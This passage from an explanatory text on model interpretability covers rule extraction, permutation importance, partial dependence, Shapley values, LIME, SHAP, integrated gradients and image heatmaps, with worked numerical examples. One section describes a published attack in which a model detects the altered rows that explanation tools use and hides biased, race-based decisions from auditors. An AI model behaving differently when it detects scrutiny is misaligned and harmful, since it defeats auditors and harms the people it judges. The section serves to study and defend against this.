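| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |

On every task, the tree that copied the network was more accurate than the tree trained directly on the data, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. The TREPAN trees were also compact. For protein-coding DNA, C4.5's tree had 155 branching points and TREPAN's had ten, though those ten contained 36 conditions in total.

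On the promoter task, the tree agreed with the true answers on 87.6% of the test cases but with the network on only 85.7%. It therefore described promoters slightly better than it described the network it was supposed to explain.

### Does it scale?

Craven and Shavlik claimed that TREPAN "scales well to large networks and problems with high-dimensional input spaces", but their largest task had 64 input variables, and no network had more than one hidden layer of 40 units. This was modest even at the time, since in 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs had published a network that recognized handwritten digits from 256 input pixels.

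The claim holds for larger networks. TREPAN only needs the network's outputs, so extra units and layers only make each query slower. The inputs are a bigger problem, because TREPAN samples each column separately and ignores how the columns depend on each other. In a table, this produces some odd cases, such as a 20-year-old patient who lives in a nursing home. In an image, nearly all the information is in how the pixels are arranged, so sampling them separately produces something close to static, and a network's outputs on static are poor evidence of how it classifies digits.

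The size limit also guarantees a short tree whatever the task, so a short tree is not evidence that the method scales. The limit can reduce fidelity. Craven and Shavlik acknowledged that describing a network faithfully may require a very large tree in some domains.

Decompositional methods can produce too many rules when a network has several layers. Suppose a rule for the output has three conditions, each about one unit in the layer below, and four alternative rules describe when each condition holds. Replacing the conditions with these rules gives 4³ = 64 combinations. If each alternative also has three conditions, the 64 new rules have up to nine conditions each. If each of those conditions again has four alternatives in the next layer down, each of the 64 rules turns into up to 4⁹ = 262,144 rules, for a total of almost 17 million. A program can delete the many rules that contradict themselves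 or repeat others, but it may have to generate them first.

Some functions need many if-then rules even when the rules are extracted correctly. The symmetry network has two hidden units and can be explained in one sentence, but expressing its function as rules about its inputs takes eight rules, one for each symmetrical row, with six conditions each. A row of 20 positions would need 1,024 rules with 20 conditions each.

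### The first tests on deep networks

In 2015 Jan Ruben Zilke, a master's student in Darmstadt, knew of no rule-extraction method that anyone had explicitly tested on a deep network. Zilke's *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks* presents one called DeepRED. It runs the training data through the network and records all activations. It then uses C4.5 to learn a decision tree that predicts the output from thresholds on the last hidden layer. For each threshold in that tree, it learns another tree from the previous layer's activations, and so on back to the inputs. Finally, it substitutes the rules into each other and deletes the impossible and redundant ones.

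DeepRED did best on a network that Zilke had built by hand, which computes whether an odd number of its eight binary inputs are on. DeepRED used 150 of the 256 possible inputs and extracted rules that were correct on the other 106. A C4.5 tree trained on the network's answers never did better than guessing, so looking inside the network clearly helped. But the correct rules contain 1,024 conditions, and no shorter set of such rules computes the same function.

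The other networks included one that distinguished handwritten zeros from other digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels (784 in total). It had hidden layers of ten and five units and classified 98.8% of the test images correctly. Zilke allowed each run 24 hours and about 10 gigabytes of memory. Four of the 21 runs finished, all with the less important pixels removed beforehand. One run that kept all the pixels produced 275,104 rules but ran out of time while checking their fidelity. The table compares the results of the finished runs against those of C4.5 trees that treated the network as a black box.

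| Method | Conditions | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRED, shortest result | 1 | 87% |
| DeepRED, a longer result | 120,426 | 94% |
| Black-box tree | 8 | about 94% |
| Black-box tree, more training data | 271 | about 96% |

So DeepRED needed about 15,000 times as many conditions as the black-box tree for the same fidelity.

On a dataset of printed letters, 26 of 36 runs finished, although that network had 70 hidden units and the digit network had 15. The dataset described each letter with 16 measurements, such as its width and height, instead of pixels, so the network's input was a table. But the comparison doesn't show whether pixel inputs caused the trouble with the digits, because the letter data also had only about a tenth as many training examples, and Zilke attributes all the runs that ran out of time to large training sets.

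### Why a short tree of pixels is still hard to read

The black-box tree with eight conditions is hard to understand, even though it is shorter than most of the trees doctors use and agrees with the network on 94% of images. Its conditions have the form "the pixel in row 14, column 15 is brighter than 50". A reader who knows what urea is can judge a threshold on urea, but to judge a threshold on this pixel, they would have to find it on a picture and work out which part of which digit usually falls there.

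The people who prepared this dataset had centred the digits and scaled them to the same size, so one can guess what a condition tests. The single condition that agreed with the network on 87% of images presumably tests a pixel near the middle, which is blank in a zero. One couldn't make even this guess with photographs, even if the conditions agreed with the network on every image.

Thresholds on single inputs are also awkward for expressing comparisons. A unit with weights of 1 and −1 can check whether one input is larger than another. A tree has to approximate this with a staircase of thresholds and, as Zilke notes, may in the worst case need one for every training example. Detecting edges in an image requires comparing neighbouring pixels, so a tree over pixels needs many branching points to do what a network does in its first layer.

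In 2017 Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton tried a decision tree whose tests use the whole image. At each branching point, their soft decision tree multiplies all 784 pixels by learned weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. They trained it by gradient descent to match both the true labels and the probabilities that a neural network gave for each digit, a technique called distillation. With eight levels, the distilled tree classified 96.76% of test digits correctly, compared with 94.45% for the same kind of tree trained on the labels alone. The network classified 99.21% correctly, making about a quarter as many errors as the distilled tree.

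Researchers can display the weights at each branching point as a picture. At one point near the bottom of a smaller tree, where only 3 and 8 were left, the weights highlighted the two areas where extra ink closes a 3 into an 8. That is a good explanation, and it describes a shape instead of a pixel. Tests higher up are harder to describe because each has to send several digits down each branch. An eight-level tree has 255 such pictures, though a single image's most likely path passes through only eight of them.

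### What carried over to deep networks

El Mekkaoui and colleagues conclude that most rule-extraction methods suit networks with at most three hidden layers. For deep networks, they consider black-box surrogates like TREPAN the best fit because these work with any architecture and training method. They warn, however, that a surrogate only approximates the network and may describe it incompletely or wrongly.

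Later work has reduced the computing problem. REM-D, a successor of DeepRED, merges rules as it generates them, and ECLAIRE avoids the exponential growth in running time. Better algorithms are less able to fix the review's other objection, which is that decompositional methods assume each hidden unit stands for something a person would recognise. El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out that in practice many units help represent each concept, and each unit helps represent many concepts. They suggest that the right terms for a rule may be patterns across groups of units, which is closer to Elman's analysis than to Towell and Shavlik's. Their review covers only feedforward networks, and they leave convolutional networks, which became the leading type for images in 2012, to future research.

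## How do methods that explain a finished model work on a table?

During the 1990s, the most accurate models for tables became too large for people to follow, because they combined dozens or hundreds of decision trees. Some of the statisticians who built these models also devised ways to explain them after training.

### Forests and the two cultures

Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of CART, had noticed that single trees are unstable. Removing a random 2 or 3% of the training cases could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error. A random forest uses this instability by growing each tree on a random sample of the cases and considering only a few randomly chosen columns at each split. Each tree then classifies a new case, and the forest returns the most common answer. Boosting also combines many trees, but grows them in sequence, with each tree correcting the errors of the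 earlier ones.

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, compared forests with single trees on ten datasets. Forests reduced the error from 12.4% to 3.4% for printed letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% for breast cancer, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for diabetes. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

Breiman's paper is best known for dividing statistics into two cultures. Data modellers assume that the world produces the data through a formula such as logistic regression, estimate its weights, and interpret them as facts about the world. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and judge a model by its predictions on new cases. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and thought they were fooling themselves. The weights describe the formula, so if the formula fits the data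 badly, conclusions drawn from the weights may be wrong.

Even a good fit doesn't show which formula is right, because several may fit equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five columns out of 30, and many of the resulting formulas will predict almost as well as the best one while using different columns. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. He wrote that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information," and recommended finding the most accurate model first and then trying to understand it.

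*Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) remarks that modern readers may find many of Breiman's prescriptions uncontroversial, but Cynthia Rudin still disputes his claim that accuracy conflicts with simplicity. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she argues that such a conflict is generally incompatible with Breiman's own Rashomon effect. If many different models are about equally accurate, some may well be simple, as long as "simple" includes GAMs and carefully optimized trees. Breiman's comparison used CART trees, which are neither. The pneumonia results support Rudin, since the GAM did at least as well as the forest.

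### Permutation importance

Breiman, in *Random Forests*, also from 2001, measured how much a forest relies on a column by scrambling that column. Each tree's random sample leaves out some of the training cases, which can serve as a test set for that tree. The procedure shuffles one column among these cases, so that every patient gets somebody else's age, say, and sends them down the tree again. With e as the forest's normal error rate on left-out cases and eⱼ as its error rate after shuffling column j,

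importance of column j = 100 × (eⱼ − e) / e.

In one of Breiman's examples, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from 16 of their votes. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. A forest that used only this vote misclassified 4.3% of members, about the same as a forest that used all 16.

Another example, in Breiman's two-cultures paper, covers 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died, and 19 columns. Logistic regression misclassified 17.4% of the patients and a random forest misclassified 12.3%. The logistic regression's standardized weights ranked columns 7 and 11 as the most important, but a logistic regression on just these two columns had an error of 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone survives (20.6%). The forest's importance scores ranked columns 12 and 17 highest, and a forest trained on either one alone had an error of 14.3%. The gap between the two full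 models is only about eight patients, so the example is weak evidence for forests in general. Still, retraining on the selected columns is a useful check on any importance score.

Using columns 12 and 17 together was no better than using one of them, because they are highly correlated. A high score for both therefore doesn't mean that a model needs both. Diaconis and Efron had earlier repeated the column selection on 500 random samples of the same patients, and none of the four columns originally selected came up in more than 60% of the samples. They concluded that nobody should take the selection too seriously. Breiman thought the selection varied because columns 12 and 17 were substitutes, so whichever entered the model first kept the other out.

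### Partial dependence

Permutation importance can rank age above blood pressure, but can't show whether the risk rises or falls with age. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced gradient boosting together with a plot that shows this. To draw it for age, one sets every patient's age to 50, leaves their other columns unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. One then does the same for 51, 52 and so on. In symbols,

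F̄(z) = (1/N) Σᵢ F(z, xᵢ),

where z is the chosen age, xᵢ stands for the other columns of patient i, and N is the number of patients. The formula works for any model that can make predictions, and Friedman mentions neural networks as one example.

If the model is a sum of curves, as a GAM is, the plot recovers the age curve up to a constant. Otherwise the average can hide a good deal. Take an invented model with three yes-or-no columns, coded 1 or 0, which predicts a patient's risk of death in percent:

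risk = 4 + 6·old + 10·urea + 2·oxygen + 8·old·urea.

Here "urea" means high urea and "oxygen" means low oxygen. The last term is an interaction that adds 8 points when a patient is old and has high urea, beyond what each adds alone. If all eight combinations are equally common, the average prediction is 10% with everyone set to young and 20% with everyone set to old. The plot therefore shows an effect of 10 points, but no patient has that effect, because old age adds 6 points when urea is normal and 14 when it is high.

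Friedman found a strong interaction between gallium and zirconium when he predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets from their other chemicals. The prediction hardly depended on either one when there was little of the other. He saw this by plotting the prediction against two columns at a time, which is about as many as a graph can show clearly.

### Shapley values

A doctor may also want to know why the model gives a particular patient a high risk. Suppose the patient is old, with high urea and low oxygen. The invented model gives her a risk of 30%, compared with 4% for a reference patient who has none of the three. To explain her risk, a method has to divide the 26-point difference among the columns.

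An obvious method is to change one column at a time to its reference value. The risk falls by 14 points for age, 18 for urea and 2 for oxygen. These add up to 34 because the interaction counts twice. In other cases the method gives too little credit. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) uses the expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one part is 1. Hiding either 1 leaves the answer unchanged, so the method assigns each a contribution of zero, although together they determine the answer.

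Their solution was the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. The players are now the columns, and v(S) is the prediction when only the columns in the set S have the patient's values. For n columns, the contribution of column i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S with i) − v(S) ),

summed over all sets S that don't contain i. For three columns there are eight sets in total, including the empty one:

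| Columns with the patient's values | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| none | 4% |
| old | 10% |
| urea | 14% |
| oxygen | 6% |
| old, urea | 28% |
| old, oxygen | 12% |
| urea, oxygen | 16% |
| all three | 30% |

Adding "old" to the empty set raises the risk by 6 points, to urea by 14, to oxygen by 6, and to urea and oxygen by 14. The formula weights these by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so

φ(old) = 6/3 + 14/6 + 6/6 + 14/3 = 10.

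The same calculation gives 14 for urea and 2 for oxygen. With the value for age, these add up to 26. Age and urea each receive half of the 8-point interaction.

Only this way of dividing the points satisfies four conditions. The contributions add up to the total. Columns that have the same effect in every set get equal contributions. A column that never changes the prediction gets zero. If two models are added together, each column's contribution is the sum of its contributions in the two models.

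On a scorecard, the Shapley value of an item is the applicant's points for that item minus the reference points. Lenders can use the same subtraction to find the reasons for a refusal. Shapley values extend this subtraction to models where the effect of one column depends on the others, but this requires a convention for dividing the effect of an interaction among the columns involved.

The choice of reference is also a convention. Štrumbelj and Kononenko filled in the missing columns by averaging over all possible values instead of using a reference patient. In the example, this raises the starting point from 4% to 15% and changes the contributions to 6, 8 and 1. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the patient with different people.

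Exact Shapley values can require a prediction for all 2ⁿ sets, which is far too many for the 46 columns of the pneumonia data. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore estimated them by sampling:

1. Draw a random order of the columns and a random row of values.
2. Give the columns that come before column i in this order the patient's values, and leave the rest as in the random row.
3. Get the model's prediction, then change column i to the patient's value and get another.
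4. Repeat this many times and average the differences.

To come within 0.01 of the true contribution 99% of the time, they needed at most about 65,000 samples per column, however many columns there were. This was still too slow for a dataset on irregular heartbeats with 279 columns, where explaining a single prediction of one boosted model took more than an hour. They also doubted that anyone would understand an explanation with a hundred or more columns.

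Štrumbelj and Kononenko stressed that the method explains the model, whether or not the model is right. They let a neural network overfit random data, and the method still described what the network had learned. In another test, a decision tree and a forest both classified an animal as a bird. The tree's prediction depended only on the animal's feathers, while the forest's also depended on its two legs and its lack of teeth and hair.

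### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, returned to the surrogate model. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), doesn't copy the whole model as TREPAN does. It only has to copy the model's behaviour near one case, so a very simple surrogate may be enough. LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where f is the model, L is the surrogate's error near the case x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In practice, LIME creates altered versions of the case by switching some of its values off at random, and gets the model's prediction for each version. It then fits a linear model with a limited number of columns, in which a version at distance D from the original has the weight exp(−D²/σ²).

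The invented patient has only eight versions, so there is no need to sample. If each switched-off column reduces a version's weight to a third, the best linear fit is

risk ≈ −0.5 + 12·old + 16·urea + 2·oxygen.

For the patient herself this gives 29.5%, close to the model's 30%. But the coefficients for age and urea differ from the Shapley values of 10 and 14, and they depend on σ, which sets the size of the neighbourhood. They equal the Shapley values if all eight versions have the same weight. If versions with more than one change get almost no weight, they approach 14 and 18, the results of changing one column at a time. A linear model without interaction terms can't represent an interaction, so its coefficients depend on how the versions are weighted.

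LIME was quick enough to use routinely. With 5,000 samples, it took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees. Ribeiro and colleagues saw it partly as a way to find mistakes. In one dataset they mention, the patient ID was strongly correlated with the diagnosis, so a model trained on it would do well on the test set and fail in practice. This would be hard to notice from the predictions alone, but an explanation would list the patient ID among the reasons.

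### SHAP and the fast algorithm for trees

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₙz′ₙ,

where z′ⱼ is 1 if input j is present and 0 if it is absent. As *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) recounts, they proved that within this class only Shapley values have three properties. *Local accuracy* means that the contributions add up to the prediction, *missingness* means that an absent input gets zero, and *consistency* means that an input's contribution can't fall when the model changes to rely on it more. The LIME fit above lacks local accuracy because it gives 29.5% instead of 30%.

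They called their method SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. A preliminary version, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), presents it as an extension of Štrumbelj's work. Its version for arbitrary models, Kernel SHAP, is a LIME fit with a special set of weights. A version with s of the n columns switched on gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ],

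where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s columns out of n. The weight is infinite when no columns or all columns are on, which forces the fit to be exact in those two cases. For the invented patient, the other six versions all get a weight of 1/3, and the fit gives exactly 10, 14 and 2. With many columns, Kernel SHAP has to sample the versions, and its answer becomes an estimate.

In 2018 Lundberg and colleagues published Tree SHAP, which computes Shapley values for forests and boosted trees without listing every subset of columns. A path through a tree of depth six tests at most six columns, and the algorithm only tracks how many subsets of each size would follow each branch. The number of steps is roughly proportional to the number of trees times the number of endpoints per tree times the square of the depth. For 500 trees with 64 endpoints each and a depth of six, it is about 1.2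 million. When a tree tests a column missing from the subset, the original version of the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Friedman had used the same procedure in 2001 to speed up partial dependence plots.

The results are exact for this way of handling missing columns, and another way would give different values. The shortcut relies on the structure of trees, so it doesn't work for a neural network trained on the same table. For trees, though, it made it practical to explain every prediction in a large dataset. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes attributions for single predictions as "extremely popular" and SHAP's software as the best-known package for computing them from Shapley values.

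### Correlated columns

Columns in real tables are usually correlated, which is a problem for all of these methods. Suppose a second invented model uses the formula risk = 4 + 20·old, and the table also has a nursing-home column that the model ignores. Half the patients are old, and in this extreme example all the old patients live in nursing homes and none of the others do. The average risk is 14% and an old patient's is 24%, so there is a difference of 10 percentage points to explain.

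One way to fill in a missing column is to draw its value from any patient in the table. Age then gets all 10 points and the nursing home gets none, which correctly describes the model. However, the calculation uses young nursing-home residents, who don't exist in the data. That is harmless with such a simple formula, but a forest or neural network wasn't trained on such patients, and its predictions for them may be arbitrary.

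The alternative is to draw values only from patients who match on the known columns. This avoids impossible patients, but knowing that someone lives in a nursing home is now enough to conclude that they are old. The expected risk is 24% whether one knows the age, the nursing home or both, so each column gets 5 points, even though the model never uses the nursing home column.

Friedman described this choice in 2001 and preferred the first kind of average for partial dependence, because the second also picks up effects that come only from associations between columns. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the second kind, but Kernel SHAP usually assumes that columns are independent, which makes the second average the same as the first. *The Explanation Game* warns that SHAP's formulation can give substantial credit to columns that play no role in the model. Permutation importance also relies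 on unrealistic rows, since shuffling ages produces young nursing-home residents. Molnar and colleagues point out that shuffling within groups of similar patients avoids these cases but changes what the score means.

The choice of method can affect how a regulator views a lender's model. If the model uses postcode but not race, and the two are correlated, the first method gives race no credit and the second gives it some, but neither result is enough to determine whether the lender discriminates.

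### Disagreement, deception and misreading

In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues published a study of what they called the disagreement problem. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed said they often got conflicting results from different explanation methods. The results might differ in which columns were most important, how those columns ranked, or whether a column raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers also compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, and found such conflicts on tables, text and images. Many practitioners dealt with the conflicts by choosing a favourite method or whichever result matched their intuition.

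The methods can disagree even when none of them has made a mistake. The invented patient's urea contributes 8, 14, 16 or 18 points, depending on the reference and the weighting. One defence of the methods is that they measure different things. In 2022 Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju put this in mathematical form, showing that LIME, Kernel SHAP and several gradient methods all approximate the model locally with a simple function, but use different neighbourhoods and measures of error. That explains the disagreement, but a user still has to decide which neighbourhood matters, and a loan applicant who receives one list of reasons will not know that another was possible.

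A dishonest developer can exploit the altered rows that LIME and SHAP create. Dylan Slack and colleagues, including Sameer Singh, one of LIME's inventors, showed this in 2020. They trained a detector to distinguish altered rows from real ones. They then built a model that makes biased decisions for real rows, for example on the basis of race alone, and switches to a harmless rule whenever the detector flags a row as altered. The explanations mainly describe the harmless rule, because most of the rows that LIME and SHAP test are altered. On data about criminal defendants, harmless columns could replace race at the top of the explanation. The trick worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

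The attack matters mainly when a company supplies explanations to an auditor or regulator, because someone debugging their own model has no reason to rig it. An auditor could make the altered rows realistic enough that the detector can't recognise them, but this requires a good model of how the columns depend on each other. If the auditor fills in missing columns to match the known ones, columns that the model ignores can again receive credit. The auditor can also test the model's decisions on real cases or examine its code, rather than rely on the explanation alone.

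People can also misunderstand an accurate explanation. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, including Caruana, interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more about their use of two tools, SHAP plots and the curves of a GAM. They had planted problems in the data, such as missing ages replaced with the average age. Few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed. Many trusted the tools too readily, and some took the existence of a plot as a sign that the model was ready to use. The study included GAMs, so its findings also apply to interpretable models. A curve that shows a data error is useful only if the reader recognises the error, as Caruana's team did with the heart rates recorded as zero.

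### The position in 2025 and 2026

Supporters of Shapley values have mostly replied by narrowing their claims. In a 2020 paper, Hugh Chen, Joseph Janizek, Lundberg and Lee argued that the right way to handle correlated columns depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how a lender's model will react to a changed application should fill in missing columns independently of the known ones, so that columns the model doesn't use get no credit. A biologist looking for genes related to a disease may prefer to share credit among correlated genes, even if the model used only one of them. This answer is reasonable, but it means that a column's SHAP value is incomplete without a statement of how the software handled the missing columns.

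Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, still count LIME and SHAP among the most influential post-hoc methods. They repeat the warnings about correlated columns, biased models and excessive trust, and mention newer measures of how stable an explanation is. They also object that equally accurate models of the same data can produce different rankings of the columns. This disagreement is a fault only if one wants to learn about the data. The rankings may still describe the models correctly, since Breiman's Rashomon effect implies that equally accurate models will rely on different columns.

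Rudin argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that, with better generalized additive models (GAMs) and optimized trees, people usually don't have to choose between an accurate model and a readable one. On a table, one can test this directly by training both. If the readable model predicts as well, people can see how it works without deciding how to divide credit for an interaction between features, or running the model on unrealistic rows such as a young nursing-home resident.

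## What happened when these methods were applied to pixels and words?

Most methods for explaining a trained model of tabular data need only its predictions or gradients, so researchers could apply them to image and text networks with few changes. Such a method returns a score for each of the photograph's 150,528 numbers. Nobody can read a list that long, so researchers displayed the scores as pictures. It took them several years to find out how easily the pictures mislead.

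### One method on two kinds of data

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues explained a prediction by its gradient, which shows how the predicted probability changes when each input variable increases slightly. They tried this on tables with named columns and on pixels.

The data covered 6,512 chemical compounds. Each of the 142 columns counted one molecular substructure, and the model predicted whether a compound causes mutations in DNA. Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures cause mutations and five protect against them. Nine of the ten had positive gradients, and when the team ranked all 142 columns by average gradient, the five protective ones had a mean rank of 138. The gradients also showed that epoxides, which usually make a compound mutagenic, made almost no difference in steroids, an exception that other researchers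 had first discussed in 1983. Chemists can check these results because each gradient corresponds to a named substructure.

Baehrens and colleagues explained a model that separated handwritten twos from eights, using images 16 pixels wide and 16 high. They drew the 256 gradients of each digit, one per pixel, as an image. They also changed the digit in small steps along its gradient and printed the results, in which some twos gained the missing strokes of an eight. This is a good explanation, but it depends largely on readers recognising strokes in a pattern of light and dark squares.

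Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did the same for a deep network trained on ImageNet. In a linear model, the weights show how much each pixel counts. A deep network isn't linear, but near a particular photograph I₀ its score for a class c is approximately

S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

One backward pass through the network computes all of w. For each pixel, the saliency map shows the largest absolute value in w among the pixel's three colours, which for the running example would give 224 × 224 = 50,176 values. Because these values are absolute, the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

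The maps tended to be bright where the object was. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. They first had to extend the bright areas to neighbouring pixels of similar colour, because a map may cover only an object's most distinctive part. Their error rate was 46.4%, although the network had been trained without the location of any object. The winner, which was trained for this task, had an error rate of 29.9%.

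Zeiler and Fergus instead used occlusion, sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the network's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball", which was also in the picture. Occlusion is easy to understand, but it has the same weakness as changing one column at a time. If a photograph contains two dogs and one is enough for the prediction, occlusion may not show that either dog matters.

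### Integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero for an input that matters a lot. Suppose a network's output is F(x) = min(1, 2x), where x is the brightness of a pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the pixel is white, F is 1 and the gradient is 0, because making the pixel slightly darker doesn't change F, even though making it black would reduce F to 0.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), by Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan, presents a remedy called integrated gradients. It compares the photograph x with a baseline x′, for example a black image, and gives pixel i the score

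IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

In practice, researchers fade the photograph in from black in perhaps 25 steps and compute the gradient at each step. They then average the gradients for each pixel and multiply the average by the pixel's distance from the baseline. In the one-pixel example, the gradient is 2 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the average is 1. The distance is also 1, so the pixel's score is 1, which is the whole change in F.

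The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), much as Shapley values add up to the difference from a reference patient. If the three columns for the invented patient with a 30% risk slide together from 0 to 1, the average gradient for "old" is 6 + 8/2 = 10, and the scores for age, urea and oxygen are 10, 14 and 2, which are also her Shapley values. The two methods can differ for more complicated formulas, but integrated gradients are much quicker to compute because they need only a few dozen backward passes, even for 150,528 inputs.

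### What to put in place of a pixel

Integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all compare a photograph with a version in which something is missing. But a network trained on whole photographs needs a colour at every point, so anything removed has to be replaced with some colour. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the replacement has to be a possible input, so a black pixel can mean either "missing" or "black".

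The choice of replacement affects the answer even for a linear model. Suppose a model's score includes the terms 2a + 4b, where a and b are the brightness of two pixels. Pixel a has brightness 0 and lies in the middle of a dog's black coat. Pixel b has brightness 0.8 and lies at the edge of the coat, where the surrounding brightness averages 0.4. Each pixel's contribution is its weight times the difference between its brightness and the replacement value.

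| Replacement | Contribution of a | Contribution of b |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 3.2 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | −1 | 1.2 |
| White (1) | −2 | −0.8 |
| Blur (average of the surroundings) | 0 | 1.6 |

With a black baseline, black pixels get a score of zero whatever their weights, so a network that recognises the dog by its black coat would appear to ignore the coat. Blurring hardly changes an evenly coloured area, and *GANMEX* (2020) warns that a blurred baseline favours fine detail. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the average of the training data, a natural baseline for a column such as age, is a uniform grey image for ImageNet. Fading in from black also produces many images that look like nothing in the training data, and the network's gradients there may be arbitrary, as a forest's predictions may be for young nursing-home residents.

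Researchers have also tried random noise and images from the training set as baselines. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reviews several comparisons in which different baselines led to different attributions, and reports that one team found none of its candidates optimal for the task. A lender has to make a similar choice of reference applicant, but people can argue about whether the average approved applicant is a fair comparison, while it is much harder to say what would make a grey image a fairer baseline than a black one.

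Neighbouring pixels cause a further problem because they are usually almost the same colour. If two neighbours had the same brightness in every photograph, a network could give them weights of 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or 30 and −20 and make identical predictions for real photographs. The gradients would differ, though, and in the last case they would suggest that one pixel supports the prediction and its neighbour opposes it. Age and nursing-home residence raised the same difficulty in tabular data, but there the reader may have good reason to care which of the two the model uses. Reporting pixels one at a time separates the effect of column 87 from that of column 88, and hardly anyone cares which of those a network uses.

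### Superpixels and patches

One way to avoid this is to score groups of pixels. LIME first uses a segmentation algorithm to divide an image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It then proceeds as it does on a table, with superpixels in place of columns, and switches a superpixel off by greying it out. The superpixels with the largest weights in the linear model are the explanation.

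An image divided into 50 superpixels has 2⁵⁰ possible sets of superpixels, or about 10¹⁵. LIME's software takes 1,000 samples by default, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019). The paper also proposes filling the gaps with content from a generative network, because photographs with grey holes are unrealistic. The altered images look more natural, but a good generator may recreate part of the dog that was removed.

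Superpixels are easier to discuss than pixels because a reader can call them "the ear" or "the grass", provided the segmentation has separated those regions. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports poor segmentation when the image is noisy or an object is partly covered, and lets users draw the regions by hand. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines segmentation for images of documents. The default algorithm groups pixels by colour and position alone, so the regions in the explanation may not match anything the network uses.

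Square patches avoid the segmentation step. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) deals with networks that receive a 224 × 224 photograph as 14 × 14 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Exact Shapley values for the 196 patches would require predictions for 2¹⁹⁶ (about 10⁵⁹) subsets, so researchers have to estimate them. Even exact values would describe grid positions whose content varies between photographs, so averaging a patch's scores over many photographs wouldn't describe the whole model the way averaging the scores for a feature like age does.

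Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning concentrates on tabular data and covers neural networks separately. One reason he gives is that neural networks learn features in their hidden layers, and uncovering those features takes special tools. Superpixels only group the input pixels, so they don't reveal the learned features.

### What heatmaps have found

Heatmaps have nevertheless exposed flaws in some models. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a model's output score backwards through the model, dividing each part's share among the parts that contributed to it. For many pictures of horses, the heatmap highlighted a tag in the corner naming the photographer's website. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had this tag. When the researchers removed it, the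 classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture as a horse.

The classifier was an older type, and a deep network trained for the same task relied much more on the horse itself. Like the asthma rule, the pattern held in the data but would have failed in use. Lapuschkin's team suspected the problem from the heatmap and confirmed it by editing the pictures. They also sorted thousands of heatmaps automatically into groups with similar patterns, because there were too many to inspect by hand.

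Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, with snow in all the wolf pictures and none of the husky pictures. They showed its predictions to 27 students. Ten trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

A heatmap could reveal the misleading cue in both cases because the cue occupied its own part of the picture. It could not show whether a network recognised huskies by the colour of their fur or by their shape, because the map would cover the dog either way.

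This may be why heatmaps are less useful for predicting what a network will do. In an online experiment, Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) showed people a network's outputs for sample images, with or without heatmaps, and asked them to predict its outputs for new images. The heatmaps helped participants notice some of the things the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its outputs.

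### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

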